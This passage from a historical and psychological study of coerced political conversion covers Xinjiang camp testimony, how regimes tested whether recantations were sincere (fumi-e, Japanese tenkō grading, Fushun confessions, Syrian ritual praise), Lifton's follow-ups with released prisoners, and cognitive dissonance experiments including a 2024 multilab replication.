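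Cameras monitored the cells, and the lights stayed on all night. Detainees took two-hour shifts staying awake to make sure nobody prayed. Guards in many places forbade detainees to speak Uyghur or Kazakh, so they had to profess loyalty in Chinese, which some of them were only starting to learn. Those learners could presumably recite a pledge without understanding much of it.

Omir Bekali, a citizen of Kazakhstan born in Xinjiang, told the Associated Press in 2018 that when he refused to follow orders, guards made him stand at a wall for five hours at a time, then put him in solitary confinement and gave him no food for a day. After twenty days in the camp he wanted to kill himself. For him, the hardest part was having to criticise himself and denounce his own people.

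### Gulbahar Haitiwaji

Haitiwaji, a Uyghur engineer, had lived in France since 2006 when her former employer, an oil company, called her back to Xinjiang in November 2016 to sign pension papers. The police there showed her a photograph of her daughter at a Uyghur demonstration in Paris. From January 2017 they held her in police cells, where guards once chained her to her bed for twenty days, and then in two camps. In late 2018, after a hearing of under ten minutes, she was sentenced to seven years of re-education.

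*Written Testimony of Gulbahar Haitiwaji* (Haitiwaji, 2023), submitted to a committee of the US Congress, describes eleven hours a day of Chinese lessons. The women thanked the country, the Party and Xi each morning, and wished Xi good health each evening. The police told Haitiwaji that the sooner she confessed, the sooner she could leave. She writes that she "gave in" because she was exhausted from the blows.

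She told Guenfoud and Davies (2021), in *Uighur woman living in France speaks out about alleged Chinese ‘re-education’ camp*, that she had decided to be a "diligent student" and "model inmate", hoping for an early release. Meanwhile, she turned to God and prayed throughout the day, hiding it from the cameras. The campaign against religion seems to have made her more religious. Hu Wei-han's opposition had also grown while he hid it.

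Pretending did not protect her as Miłosz thought ketman protected some people, and she took no pleasure in outwitting anyone. She felt she was losing her sense of self, could no longer picture her family's faces, and by the end felt "nothing". Unlike Hu or Robert Chao, she does not report coming to believe anything she recited. She describes something closer to the emotional withdrawal of the prisoners in Korea.

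Isolation, hunger and fear could have caused this damage on their own, so it is hard to say how much the pretence contributed. However, The New Arab's *How Gulbahar Haitiwaji survived a Chinese re-education camp* (2022), a review of her memoir, connects the damage with the constant self-criticism and repentance, which she felt had emptied her of who she had been.

Her hardest performance came at the end and involved her family. In March 2019, after six days of interrogation, officials coached her to say on film that her husband had taken "a wrong turn" in France and led their daughter astray. They moved her to a comfortable apartment with eleven guards. From there she phoned home, pretending to be alone while officers took notes, and had to persuade her daughter to take down a Facebook page about her mother's disappearance. She hoped her husband would understand what she could not say openly.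 That August a judge declared her innocent and she flew back to France.

She felt guilty about the film and the calls. Some old friends in the Uyghur community kept their distance, unsure whether she had only feigned loyalty to get home or had agreed to inform on her neighbours for the police. She said she understood.

The Chinese embassy in Paris called her a separatist and a terrorist and said she had lived a "normal life" in Xinjiang, though it admitted that the authorities had arrested her. Her story agrees with those of more than a dozen other Uyghurs whom ABC News interviewed, but she could tell it only because France had pressed for her release. Nearly all the people who have spoken freely about the camps have left China, and many of them had foreign family or citizenship. Of the 40 people OHCHR interviewed, 16 were Kazakhs, although Xinjiang has several times as many Uyghurs as Kazakhs.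 A detainee who really came to agree with the Party would probably have stayed, and his neighbours could not safely tell a foreigner whether they believed him.

### Statements on film

Government-affiliated media have published many videos in which detainees or graduates praise the centres and say they were saved from extremism. Former detainees told OHCHR that guards had instructed them to be positive in front of visitors. Before a foreign delegation came, guards told one group to say that "everything was fine", that the food was acceptable, and that they went home every night.

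The best-known video showed the musician Abdurehim Heyit. On 9 February 2019 the Turkish foreign ministry announced that he had died in custody. The next day Chinese state media released a short video in which Heyit gave the date and said that he was under investigation, that he was in good health, and that nobody had abused him. Some Uyghurs abroad suspected that the footage had been altered. Others began asking China, under the hashtag #MeTooUyghur, to release videos of their own missing relatives.

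Families did not expect honest statements from films made in custody, but a film could show that a person was alive on a certain day and roughly how he looked, which many of them had no other way to learn. The Turkish ministry appears to have been wrong about Heyit's death. But he could not have complained of abuse on camera without risking more of it, so his denial is very weak evidence that he was not abused.

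In 2021 *The New York Times* and ProPublica analysed more than 3,000 short videos in which people in Xinjiang, apparently ordinary residents, denied any oppression. Many used the same phrases, for example that they were "very free". The repetition suggests a script, but it does not show what each speaker thought, since a contented person can read out a script too. Haitiwaji's family, who received such statements from her, had to guess what she really thought.

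Detainees still had to perform loyalty after their release. Some had to sign a promise to say nothing about the centres, and one said that officials had threatened punishment "for the whole family". Officials assigned to live with Uyghur families could keep watching former detainees at home.

### What the leaks confirm

In 2019 ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, published the China Cables, which include an operations manual for the camps. Under the manual, staff had to maintain strict secrecy, never allow an escape, and promote inmates' repentance and confession. The manual also set out a points system for behaviour. China called the documents fabrications. The Karakax List became public in February 2020, and the Xinjiang Police Files in May 2022. The police files contain the Konasheher spreadsheets, photographs of shackled and hooded detainees beside armed guards,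 and instructions that reportedly allowed guards to shoot people who tried to escape.

OHCHR verified some of these documents and judged them highly likely to be authentic. It could not verify others, though it saw no sign that they were false, and it never relied on a leaked document alone.

The documents disprove the claim that the centres were voluntary schools. They confirm that armed police guarded the centres, that officials detained people for ordinary religious and family behaviour, and that repentance was an official goal. Much of what former detainees describe rests on their word. They report beatings in interrogation rooms away from the cells and rapes in rooms without cameras, which were unlikely to be recorded. OHCHR found these accounts credible but could not tell how widespread the sexual violence was. The files also contain little evidence of what detainees believed, since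 an official who recorded a good attitude was recording what the detainee had shown him.

### After 2019

OHCHR could not confirm that the centres had closed, and it thought the state had shifted towards imprisoning people. In 2017 Xinjiang's courts sentenced 86,655 people to five years or more, over ten times as many as in 2016. The figures do not show how many were Uyghurs or what their offences were. Anyone sentenced that year to more than ten years who serves the full term will still be in prison in late 2026.

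In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the assessment. Two years after publishing it, the human rights office said that many of the laws and policies it had criticised were still in place. China has not changed its account. In *Xinjiang in its most prosperous period ever* (2025), a press release on a government white paper, the state broadcaster CGTN reported that the region was enjoying the best period of development in its history. Independent investigators still cannot work freely there, and a resident who told them otherwise would be taking a serious risk.

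## How regimes tested whether conversions were sincere

Guards in Xinjiang learned very little from hearing detainees thank the Party every morning, because detainees who hated the Party had as much reason to say the words as those who admired it. Every regime that demanded a change of mind had this problem. Officials tried to solve it with sincerity tests, procedures meant to distinguish real conversions from pretended ones.

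### What passing a test proves

A test helps only if pretenders pass it less often than believers do. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 prisoners say they have converted and 300 of them mean it. Before any test, an official who picks one at random has a 30 per cent chance of picking a sincere convert. The table gives the results of three possible tests.

| Test | Sincere prisoners who pass (of 300) | Pretenders who pass (of 700) | Sincere share of all who pass |
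|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 95% of the sincere and 80% of pretenders pass | 285 | 560 | 34% |
| Harder: 80% of the sincere and 40% of pretenders pass | 240 | 280 | 46% |
| Perverse: 80% of the sincere and 95% of pretenders pass | 240 | 665 | 27% |

The easy test barely improves on a guess, even though it passes nearly every sincere convert. The harder test does better, but it fails 60 sincere converts, and most of the people who pass are still pretending. The perverse test leaves the official worse informed than before. Such a test could easily occur in practice, since people with something to hide prepare more carefully. In the Chinese army, Kirkpatrick and Uliassi found that frightened men took more care over criticism meetings than relaxed men did.

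A test's usefulness depends on the ratio between the pass rates of sincere prisoners and pretenders. The odds that a prisoner is sincere start at 3 to 7. Passing the harder test, which 80 per cent of sincere prisoners and 40 per cent of pretenders pass, doubles those odds to 6 to 7. Passing it again would raise them to 12 to 7, a probability of about 63 per cent, but only if the pretenders were as likely to fail the second time as the first. If they passed because they had learned the answers, they will keep passing, and the official will learn nothing new by repeating the test.

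### Confession and the judgment of cellmates

Chinese interrogators relied heavily on making prisoners rewrite their histories and looking for gaps and contradictions, on the theory that a liar forgets what he invented. *Political captives in East Asia* (Kushner, 2026) describes the case of Kojima Takao, a Japanese lieutenant held as a war criminal at Fushun prison in north-eastern China, where the authorities gathered such prisoners from the summer of 1950. His guards kept criticising him for writing what he thought would please them. When they let him write home, they criticised the letters too, because he had praised his surroundings and said nothing about himself. He did not finish an acceptable confession, more than a hundred pages long, until 1955.

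The guards had reason to distrust answers aimed at the examiner, which are weak evidence of belief. But Kojima became less and less able to separate what had happened from what they wanted to hear, so the test was damaging the memory it was supposed to check. Because he had committed real crimes, investigators could compare his confession with other evidence. The American airmen in Korea had to make their invented stories of germ warfare agree with one another's, and some succeeded. A consistent confession therefore shows that the prisoner has settled on one version, but not that the version is true.

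The psychiatrist Noda Masaaki, who interviewed Kojima and other former prisoners decades later, concluded that most of them came to terms with their past only after returning to ordinary life in Japan. If he is right, the guards accepted confessions as proof of a change that, for most of them, had not yet happened. A former Chinese prisoner quoted by Kushner thought interrogation was "not so much a matter of outwitting the interrogator as of outlasting him".

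The prisoners' release dates also suggest that officials did not rely on the test. In 1956 the minister of public security, Luo Ruiqing, said that war criminals might go free if they had shown that they had worked to reform themselves. China had already released most of the Japanese by then, but it kept the captured Chinese Nationalists until 1959 or later, although the same guards had generally put both groups through the same process. Japanese officers are unlikely to have become sincere communists three years faster than Nationalist ones, so China more likely released them earlier because it wanted better relations with Japan.

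Cellmates and fellow students could judge a person better than an interrogator in some respects, because they heard how he talked when he was tired or angry. But their own interests also affected how they treated him. Hu Wei-han's fellow students had to answer for every thought summary they approved, so a sincere writer could expect to be treated as harshly as a pretender. Members of Robert Chao's group, by contrast, had agreed to pretend together, and the man they ostracised for overacting might have been the only sincere one among them.

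### Denouncing others

Because prisoners could easily recant without meaning it, some governments also demanded acts that would be painful to perform. After the Chinese Nationalists lost the mainland and retreated to Taiwan in 1949, they stopped accepting a communist's recantation as sufficient proof of sincerity. Kushner explains that a prisoner had to inform on fellow detainees and report any underground activity he knew about. Even after finishing his sentence, he had to pass a kind of examination before he could leave. On Green Island, the main camp for political prisoners, guards also pressed inmates to have anti-communist slogans tattooed on them. The tattooing was officially voluntary, but after an act of defiance in 1953 the authorities sent fourteen men who had refused it for a second trial on charges of rebellion.

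Getting a tattoo or denouncing someone is harder than making a speech, but it is as hard for some sincere converts as it is for pretenders. A man may sincerely give up communism and still be unable to send a friend to prison, while an opportunist can do it without much trouble. The Chinese Communists demanded that Hu and the physics student George Chen denounce their fathers. How a person responds to such a demand depends at least as much on attachment to family as on politics.

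Denunciations are also an unreliable source of information. Zeng Yongxian, a Taiwanese communist detained in 1952 for just over a year, later wrote about a vegetable seller whom a police informant had called a communist after the two quarrelled. The man was about to face a military court for sedition when Zeng, whom the authorities had asked to check police files for errors, found that the charge was baseless.

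Governments still had good reason to keep demanding denunciations, because denouncing others changed an informer's position whatever he believed. Officials had sent Zeng to the countryside to persuade other underground members to give themselves up. After that he could hardly have rejoined the movement, and he worked for Taiwan's Investigation Bureau until he retired in the 1990s. He described his detention as fairly relaxed, with guards and prisoners eating at the same table, so he may well have changed his mind. But he would have had almost as much reason to stay if he had not.

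### Treading on the image

Japanese officials had devised a more ingenious test three centuries earlier. The Tokugawa shoguns banned Christianity throughout Japan in 1614, and from the late 1620s officials in Nagasaki made people step on a picture of Christ or the Virgin Mary. Both the image and the ceremony are usually called *fumi-e*, from the words for treading and picture. A Buddhist was expected to step on the image without qualms, whereas a Catholic would think he was endangering his soul. In the terms of the table, the officials were looking for an act that most secret Christians could not perform.

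Inquisitors in Japan also watched how people behaved when they stepped on the Christian image. Inoue Masashige, who directed the campaign against Christians in the middle of the seventeenth century, left notes describing women who turned red, breathed hard and sweated as they did it. He thought some were secretly venerating the image. These signs may have identified real Christians, but a nervous Buddhist might also turn red and sweat in front of an inquisitor.

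The test probably worked best at first, when Christians did not know what to expect and had priests who told them to refuse. Later, Christians without priests could rely on a 1603 text on contrition, which taught that God could forgive a person who repented perfectly, even without confession to a priest. A family could therefore tread on the image and then pray for forgiveness at home. In Nagasaki the ceremony became part of the New Year calendar, and the courtesans of the pleasure quarter dressed up for it. In 1805 officials in the Amakusa islands, where people also had to tread on the images, discovered more than five thousand villagers practising a secret faith. The officials chose to treat the villagers as people who had slipped into improper customs, which avoided a mass execution and the question of how so many Christians had passed the test.

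Protestants would have found the test easier still, since many of them thought such images idolatrous. Officials had to know what the hidden belief forbade before they could design an act that only a pretender would be reluctant to perform, and believers could quietly change what it forbade.

The shoguns also required Buddhist temples to certify that each household was affiliated with them, which made the local priest a permanent witness. Lyons sees a modern version of this arrangement in Japan's supervision of former communists in the 1930s.

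### Grades of conversion in Japan

The Japanese Justice Ministry was counting recantations before the wave of 1933. An October 1931 survey, which Fuke cites, classed 63 of 256 prisoners convicted under the Peace Preservation Law as having changed direction, 97 as likely to, and 96 as neither. In December 1932 the ministry told prosecutors that they could watch a suspect's conduct for a time before deciding whether to charge him, so his behaviour outside prison became part of the evidence.

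After the communist leaders Sano Manabu and Nabeyama Sadachika recanted and hundreds of prisoners followed, two classes and a remainder no longer seemed enough. Deguchi (2025), in *日本法理研究会への道*, a study of the prosecutors who dealt with political prisoners, prints the scheme that the ministry's prisons bureau issued in December 1933:

- **Converts** had given up revolutionary ideas. They had also sworn to leave all social movements, or planned to work in legal ones, or had not yet decided.
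- **Semi-converts** were wavering and likely to give up revolutionary ideas, or still held them but had sworn to leave all social movements.
- **Non-converts** were everyone else.

Prison officials also had to record why each man had changed, choosing from religious faith, family affection, rethinking communist theory, national feeling, health or character, regret at being imprisoned, and "other". The scheme was fairly realistic. It allowed for someone like the economist Kawakami Hajime, who had announced he was giving up political activity but remained a Marxist, and for a prisoner who had changed because he hated prison. But most of the information came from the prisoners, who wanted to be released.

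Under the 1933 scheme, officials judged a prisoner's conversion only by what he had abandoned. The Thought Criminals Protection and Supervision Law of 1936 kept people under observation after their release, and its officials wanted to know what a convert now believed. In 1937 Moriyama Takeichirō, who had drafted the law, described conversion in five stages. A person could leave supervision only at the fourth stage, when he "completely" understood the Japanese spirit, or at the fifth, when he lived by it. A man who counted as a convert in 1933 for renouncing revolution might therefore fall short in 1937 even if his views had not changed.

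Prosecutors struggled to define the Japanese spirit. Osabe Kingo, a prosecutor in Nagoya, spent three months in 1936 studying how to handle thought criminals. He compared what philosophers, religious thinkers, educated people, right-wing activists and left-wing prisoners understood by the term, and concluded that no scientific definition was possible. He thought that all Japanese already possessed the spirit and could grasp it by practising reflection and tolerance in daily life. Lyons notes that Osabe ended a 450-page report on thought crime by confessing that he had once been a leftist himself. In May 1938 another prosecutor, Sano Shigeki, who headed the supervision centre in Yokohama, told his colleagues that he doubted anyone alive could explain the idea briefly and plainly.

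Without a definition of conversion, supervisors could not identify pretenders by their answers or assure sincere men that they had answered correctly, so they had to judge prisoners by their manner. Lyons describes how chaplains ranked conversions as "horizontal", only a change of politics, or "vertical", a religious awakening. The model statements they circulated taught prisoners how to make their conversions appear vertical.

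Supervision tested conduct as well as words. The law set up 22 supervision centres in the home islands, and Ward counts seven more in Korea and one in Dalian, a port in north-eastern China under Japanese control. Volunteers visited converts at home and watched their neighbourhoods. The system had more than 35,000 volunteers by 1941, but only 2,888 converts were on parole and under surveillance by 1942, and the volunteers were soon watching ordinary parolees too. Pretending for years in front of neighbours is harder than pretending for an hour in front of a chaplain. But the volunteers could see only whether a man had a job, a settled family and no communist friends, so a Marxist keeping quiet until the war ended would have looked much the same as a contented former Marxist.

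Sincere converts stayed under suspicion as well. People on parole or with suspended sentences came under supervision automatically, whatever they believed. Moriyama thought even a man who had fully converted might need supervision if his home life or livelihood was unstable, since bad influences could undo the change.

The final results are weak evidence of whether any one person was sincere. The ministry's record of 1943 lists about 98.5 per cent of the communists it covered as having passed. If 30 per cent of them had been sincere, and all of those had passed, the sincere would still have made up only about 30.5 per cent of those who passed. The same holds for any other starting figure, because a test that passes nearly everyone cannot change the estimate much.

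### Scores and house guests in Xinjiang

The most elaborate recent tests are in Xinjiang. The camps' operations manual, which journalists published in 2019, required staff to score each detainee on ideological change, study and discipline, and tied the scores to rewards, punishments and family contact. Detainees normally had to stay at least a year and reach the required standard before officials could consider releasing them, and local officials were to monitor them for another year after release.

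Scoring lets officials compare people over months and makes a single good performance less useful, but it also shows detainees exactly what to perform. Gulbahar Haitiwaji, the Uyghur engineer who decided to be a model inmate while hiding her prayers from the cameras, was doing what the points system rewarded. A person who agreed with the Party but learned Chinese slowly would have lost marks for study.

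From 2016 the Chinese government sent more than a million civil servants to stay with mostly Uyghur and Kazakh households as "relatives", in many cases for several days every couple of months. In the online magazine ChinaFile in 2018, the anthropologist Darren Byler described how these guests tested their hosts. They might offer a cigarette or a beer, hold out a hand to someone of the opposite sex, or bring minced meat for dumplings without saying what animal it came from, and then watch for hesitation. They also asked the children questions, since children were less likely to lie.

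These experiments resemble the *fumi-e*, since each requires something a devout Muslim would avoid, and they have the same weaknesses. A believer can drink the beer and ask forgiveness, as Islamic law allows under threat, and a person with no religion may refuse it because he dislikes beer. The children's answers were probably the most informative part, because a child has not learned which answers are expected. But they also made parents afraid to speak honestly at home, so some will have hidden their convictions from their children, who would then have had nothing to report.

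Psychologists have found a better way to detect compliance, by comparing the answers people give when they are watched with those they give when they believe nobody is watching. Kelman used this comparison in his experiment with the powerful speaker. A police state that puts cameras in cells and officials in spare rooms cannot use it, because people expect to be watched.

### When acting is enough

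Some governments may not want to know whether professed loyalty is sincere. The political scientist Lisa Wedeen made this argument in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), a study of Syria under Hafez al-Assad, who ruled from 1970 to 2000. Official speeches and newspapers praised him in terms that hardly anyone could take seriously, once calling him the country's "premier pharmacist". Wedeen did her research in Syria and found that neither the participants in the ceremonies nor the organisers believed the claims, and that each side knew this about the other. The government required citizens only to act "as if" they revered him.

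She thought this was an effective way to rule because making people say ridiculous things in public showed that the government could force them to, made each of them an accomplice, and made clear to everyone what could be said aloud. In her view, the absurdity helped, because a man who praises a sensible policy may simply agree with it, while one who praises the president's skill as a pharmacist is almost certainly obeying.

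Wedeen describes a Syrian soldier she calls M. A senior officer visiting his unit ordered the men to describe what they had dreamt the night before. One said he had seen the leader's image in the sky, with soldiers climbing ladders of fire to kiss it, and others came up with similar dreams. When M's turn came, he said he had seen his mother working as a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. The army beat him and discharged him. The officer was testing whether his men would make something up. The exercise was worthless as a test of sincerity, since nobody can check a dream. In China, where the party did care what soldiers thought, men worried about what they might shout in their sleep.

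Her argument helps explain why officials kept using tests that did not work. Nagasaki continued its annual treading for more than two centuries. It was an inefficient way to find Christians, but it reminded each household every year that the shogun could order it. The same may be true of the morning thanks in Xinjiang. Solzhenitsyn had explained compulsory lying in the Soviet Union in much the same way.

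The idea that regimes wanted only a performance does not explain every case. The guards at Fushun spent years rejecting Kojima's confessions because he had obviously written them to please, which would make no sense if a performance had been enough. Japanese prosecutors would not have agonised over how to define the Japanese spirit if any definition would do. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a government never wanted belief or settled for acting after failing to produce it. Assad's Ba'ath Party, for example, had begun with a programme of Arab nationalism and socialism that many of its members sincerely believed in.

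A government that accepts outward compliance can also be surprised in the way Kuran described. Protests spread across Syria in March 2011, eleven years after Assad's son Bashar succeeded him, and crowds pulled down statues of the father and tore up portraits of the son. This fits Wedeen's claim that many people had only been acting. But other Syrians fought for the government for years afterwards. Both groups had taken part in the same ceremonies, so the government could not have used the ceremonies to predict who would turn against it.

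## Whether hidden convictions survived the pretence

Officials had to judge a conversion while the convert was still in their power, but a psychiatrist could question him after he had gone home. Lifton studied 25 Westerners who had been through thought reform in Chinese prisons. He first interviewed most of them in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, soon after their release, and visited some of them in Europe and Asia in the summer of 1958. He describes meetings with six, and through letters and acquaintances he had news of 21 altogether.

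Most of the released Western prisoners Lifton studied had gone back to their old convictions and spoke more harshly of communism than they had before their arrest. He counted only one true convert among them, and knew of one or two more among the scores of other released prisoners he had heard about. Thought reform therefore failed as an attempt to win Westerners over. Lifton also believed that nobody who went through it ever completely lost the picture it gave them of the world and of themselves, a claim that is harder to check.

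### Three years after prison

The convert was a French Jesuit whom Lifton calls Father Simon and first met in 1958. Simon had taught science in China for twenty years. After stubborn resistance in prison, he accepted everything his captors told him about politics and economics, but on religion he would not give them a "blank check". He called his imprisonment "one of the best periods of my life". Back in France, his superiors let him think what he liked so long as he did not proclaim it too loudly. He spoke freely mainly to volunteer drivers on long trips to preach in outlying districts. His admiration for the Chinese Communists only isolated him, which is a good reason to think it was sincere.

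Miss Darrow, a missionary's daughter, had also seemed converted when Lifton first met her. She was now slowly becoming more critical of the Chinese government, though she felt like a traitor whenever she spoke against it.

Other prisoners had left China visibly confused. Father Vechten, a Dutch priest, had led a cell of Westerners and made many concessions to protect them. He was ashamed of these because nobody had tortured him, and he thought torture would have excused them. Three weeks after he got home, a car hit his new motorbike, and he spent two years in hospitals. Lifton thinks guilt played a large part in the accident, but the car struck Vechten from behind, so this is mostly speculation. It is clearer that talking helped him recover. He saw it as a turning point when a senior churchman assured him that men who had been tortured were in no harder a position than he was. By 1958 he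 still accused himself constantly and expected others to do the same. When a colleague blamed his racket for a bad shot at table tennis, Vechten joked that a Chinese prison would teach him what was really his own fault. But he also hated the Communists more than before.

A German merchant, Mr Kallmann, called the Communist world unacceptable but introduced criticism and self-criticism sessions at home to teach his family democracy. His young children confessed frankly at first, but later had too much homework to attend. Father Luca, an Italian missionary, spoke out against the Chinese government. In prison he had written a letter under duress to a young Chinese Catholic girl, denouncing his own activities as an organiser. He later sent her a gift to make amends, but she refused it out of fear for her safety. When Lifton asked whether any of the ideas had stayed with him, Luca said he sometimes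 contradicted them and sometimes accepted them. For instance, he had become more sympathetic to co-operatives that would free peasants from moneylenders.

The apparent resisters told the simplest stories, and Lifton trusted them least. Bishop Barker, a Belgian of about seventy, told another former prisoner that he had "not confessed anything", although Lifton knew that he had. A second priest lectured confidently on thought reform and denied having any difficulties. After nearly two hours he admitted that for months after his release, whenever he saw a staircase, he had thought it would be a good place to jump from.

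The priests' faith survived in every case Lifton describes, including Simon's. Like the early Shi'a, a priest could return to people who shared his beliefs. He also had the rite of confession and colleagues who wanted him back. But being among them gave him a strong reason to say his faith had never wavered.

### The Japanese prisoners from Fushun

Most of what the Japanese war criminals confessed in China was true. China held about a thousand of them at Fushun and a smaller number at Taiyuan, in Shanxi province. In the summer of 1956 its courts sentenced 45 men to prison terms of eight to twenty years, and the government sent more than a thousand others home without trial. The Japanese novelist Hino Ashihei visited Fushun in 1955. According to *Behind the Curtain*, a chapter of *The Geography of Injustice*, he wrote of a "human renovation" there but noted that the men were still prisoners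 ten years after the war.

In 1957 the returned men founded an association, usually known as Chūkiren, and published accounts of the atrocities they had committed. The publisher soon withdrew the first book under pressure from the Japanese right, but members went on testifying until the association dissolved in 2002, when they were very old. In 2000 two of them told a people's tribunal in Tokyo about rapes they had committed. Yuasa Ken, an army doctor held at Taiyuan, spent decades telling audiences how he had practised surgery on living Chinese prisoners.

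Nationalist critics in Japan said the Chinese had brainwashed these men. The men had been vulnerable, since their accusers decided whether they would ever go home. A Chinese internal report of May 1956, quoted in *Behind the Curtain*, describes Taiyuan prisoners who seemed to want to admit their crimes but were so afraid of the coming trials that some nights they could not sleep. The veterans also stayed grateful to their guards. In the 1960s the association split for about twenty years over quarrels arising from the Cultural Revolution, which suggests that some members had come home with loyalty to Chinese politics as well as guilt.

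But they had little to gain by upholding their confessions in Japan, where employers distrusted them and the police watched them. Plenty of people there would have been glad to hear them retract. Other evidence confirms the kinds of crime they described. Yuasa said that doctors and nurses who had served with him could not understand why anyone had called him a war criminal, since they had all thought such operations normal.

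The dispute partly rests on a false choice between indoctrination and remorse, since a man may feel real remorse for a real crime that he first faced under coercion. If Noda was right that most of the prisoners came to terms with their past only in Japan, the guards only began that process. Kelman's idea of identification also fits in part, since these men met one another for 45 years and so kept up the relationships behind their belief. Former prisoners who never spoke in public left no testimony and may have thought quite differently.

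### Paying people to lie

Kojima Takao, one of the Fushun prisoners, began by writing what he thought his guards wanted to hear and gradually lost track of how it differed from what he believed. Psychologists have studied in the laboratory whether saying something can change what a person believes. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend an hour on deliberately dull tasks, such as loading spools onto a tray and giving pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter then asked some of them to tell the next student, who was actually his assistant, that the tasks were enjoyable. He offered half of these men one dollar and the other half twenty dollars (more than two hundred today). Later an interviewer asked all the men how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

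The men who had lied for one dollar rated the tasks much higher than the other men did. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. A man who found the tasks dull but had said they were fun could justify the lie if he had been paid twenty dollars. One dollar was too little, so a man paid that much reduced his discomfort by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad.

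Daryl Bem thought attitudes could change without discomfort. In his view, people often learn their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they have done and whether the circumstances explain it. In 1967 he played students a recording that described one man's part in the experiment and asked them to guess how he had rated the tasks. Their guesses differed from the actual ratings but followed the same pattern.

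| What the man did | Average rating by the men themselves (20 per group) | Average guess by Bem's listeners (25 per group) |
|---|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 | −1.56 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 | +0.52 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 | −1.96 |

Critics replied that the man, unlike Bem's listeners, knew what he had thought of the tasks before he lied. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper found evidence that discomfort causes the change of opinion. They gave students an inactive pill before having them write an essay they disagreed with. Those who expected the pill to make them tense did not change their opinions, presumably because they blamed the pill for how they felt.

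Bem's theory also led him to an experiment on confession. In *Inducing Belief in False Confessions* (1966), he trained people to tell the truth under a light of one colour and to lie under a light of another. He then had them make false statements about something they had done shortly before. They were more likely to misremember what they had done if they had made the statement under the light they associated with truth.

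Most of these experiments were small, with ten to twenty-five people in a group. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the version that became standard after 1959, in which researchers vary how free people feel and do not use money. It followed a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper that had found a very large effect with ten students per group.

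The new team recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and analysed the answers of 3,822. Experimenters asked two groups to write arguments for a policy that most students opposed, usually higher tuition fees. They reminded one group that writing was completely up to them and simply told the other to begin. A third group wrote about something neutral. Afterwards all the students rated the policy from 1 (strong disagreement) to 9. The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will move further towards the policy than those who are told to write. The students reminded of their choice averaged 2.60 and those told to write averaged 2.66, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

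Both groups that had argued for the policy disliked it less than the group that had written about something neutral. This supports the idea that arguing for a position shifts opinion a little, regardless of how freely a person does it. The students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. They still clearly opposed the policy, with averages near 2.6.

Defenders of the theory objected that students who were told to write still felt moderately free. These students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, compared with 6.50 in the group reminded that they could refuse. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that in nine earlier studies the supposedly constrained group had felt even freer, yet researchers had counted the results as support for the theory. None of the roughly one hundred earlier experiments they list had an analysis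 plan published in advance. They do not claim to have disproved dissonance, and they tested choice rather than payment, so they have not directly contradicted Festinger and Carlsmith's own result, though it now has much less supporting evidence.

### From the laboratory to the prison

Festinger's theory and Bem's both predict that a prisoner who signs a false confession under torture will change his mind less than one who signs it under lighter pressure. A threat of death explains a false confession even better than twenty dollars explains a lie, so the tortured prisoner has no need to believe what he signed. Kelman's finding that pupils changed their opinions about comic books more when they were under less pressure is consistent with this prediction.

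Some of the history fits this prediction. None of the airmen whom the Chinese pressed hardest in Korea came to believe fully in his guilt, while Hu Wei-han and George Chen, who were students rather than prisoners, came to believe a good deal of what they were taught. The prediction might also explain why Chinese interrogators were reluctant to tell a man what to confess, which Biderman found irrational. A prisoner who had to work out his own confession would have found it harder to tell himself that someone had dictated it.

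These comparisons are weak evidence for the theory, though, because the groups differed in much more than pressure. Hu and Chen already had some sympathy for the Communists, and the airmen were officers captured in a war. Collaborators in the Korean camps often worked for cigarettes and fruit, which looks like the one-dollar condition, yet hardly any of them converted. They had also watched other men starve, so perhaps the reward was not small. The theory doesn't explain much if researchers can classify the same reward as large or small after they know the result.

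No experimenter can ethically recreate the conditions of a Chinese prison cell. In the 2024 study, "low choice" meant that students were told to start writing, though they could still refuse and leave. They wrote about fees for at most five minutes and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. Prisoners spent months or years disowning their religion, family or country while short of sleep and dependent on people who demanded agreement. *Coercive Persuasion* attributes a good deal of change to those relationships, which the experiments leave out. Strong convictions may also change less readily than opinions on tuition. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with firm views may both change less and feel less free when they have to argue the other side.

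*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, cites evidence from outside psychology, including studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing. Conscripts at least face real compulsion, but most do not have to renounce a belief.

The mechanisms may also work differently in prison. If dissonance depends on discomfort that a person cannot otherwise explain, as Zanna and Cooper's pill experiment suggests, an exhausted and frightened prisoner has other explanations for it. The Chinese soldiers who kept their army life separate from the rest of their lives may have felt no conflict. Writing arguments, however, seems to affect people's opinions whether they chose to write them or were told to. If this also holds in prison, a detainee who chants slogans in a language he barely knows is less likely to lose his convictions than one who has to write a thought summary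 in his own words, because only the second has to find reasons.

### What people say afterwards

Former prisoners often had something to gain by saying they had pretended. Airmen back from Korea were talking to the service that could discipline them, and Japanese communists after 1945 faced a party that despised recantation. Governments, however, gained from claiming that prisoners had sincerely changed. According to *Behind the Curtain*, Premier Zhou Enlai asked visiting Japanese members of parliament in October 1955 what they thought of the war criminals they had just seen. China was courting Japan at the time, and prisoners who seemed humane and contrite helped its diplomacy whether or not they were sincere.

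Historians usually give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. By this rule, Simon and the Fushun veterans are more reliable witnesses to their own conversions than the airmen are to their own pretence. The rule is only a rough guide, because people also want to think well of themselves. Bishop Barker gained no money or safety by saying he had confessed nothing, but the claim let him keep seeing himself as the hero he had wanted to be since childhood.

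Lifton found that the distortions were predictable. Apparent resisters forgot their concessions, and apparent converts forgot the brutality. Simon told Lifton that the Chinese had kept him awake for only one night. A European cellmate remembered Simon being interrogated for three days without sleep, and said that an inspector had spat in Simon's face ten times when the two were alone. The cellmate presumably heard about the spitting from Simon, who must then have told the story quite differently in prison.

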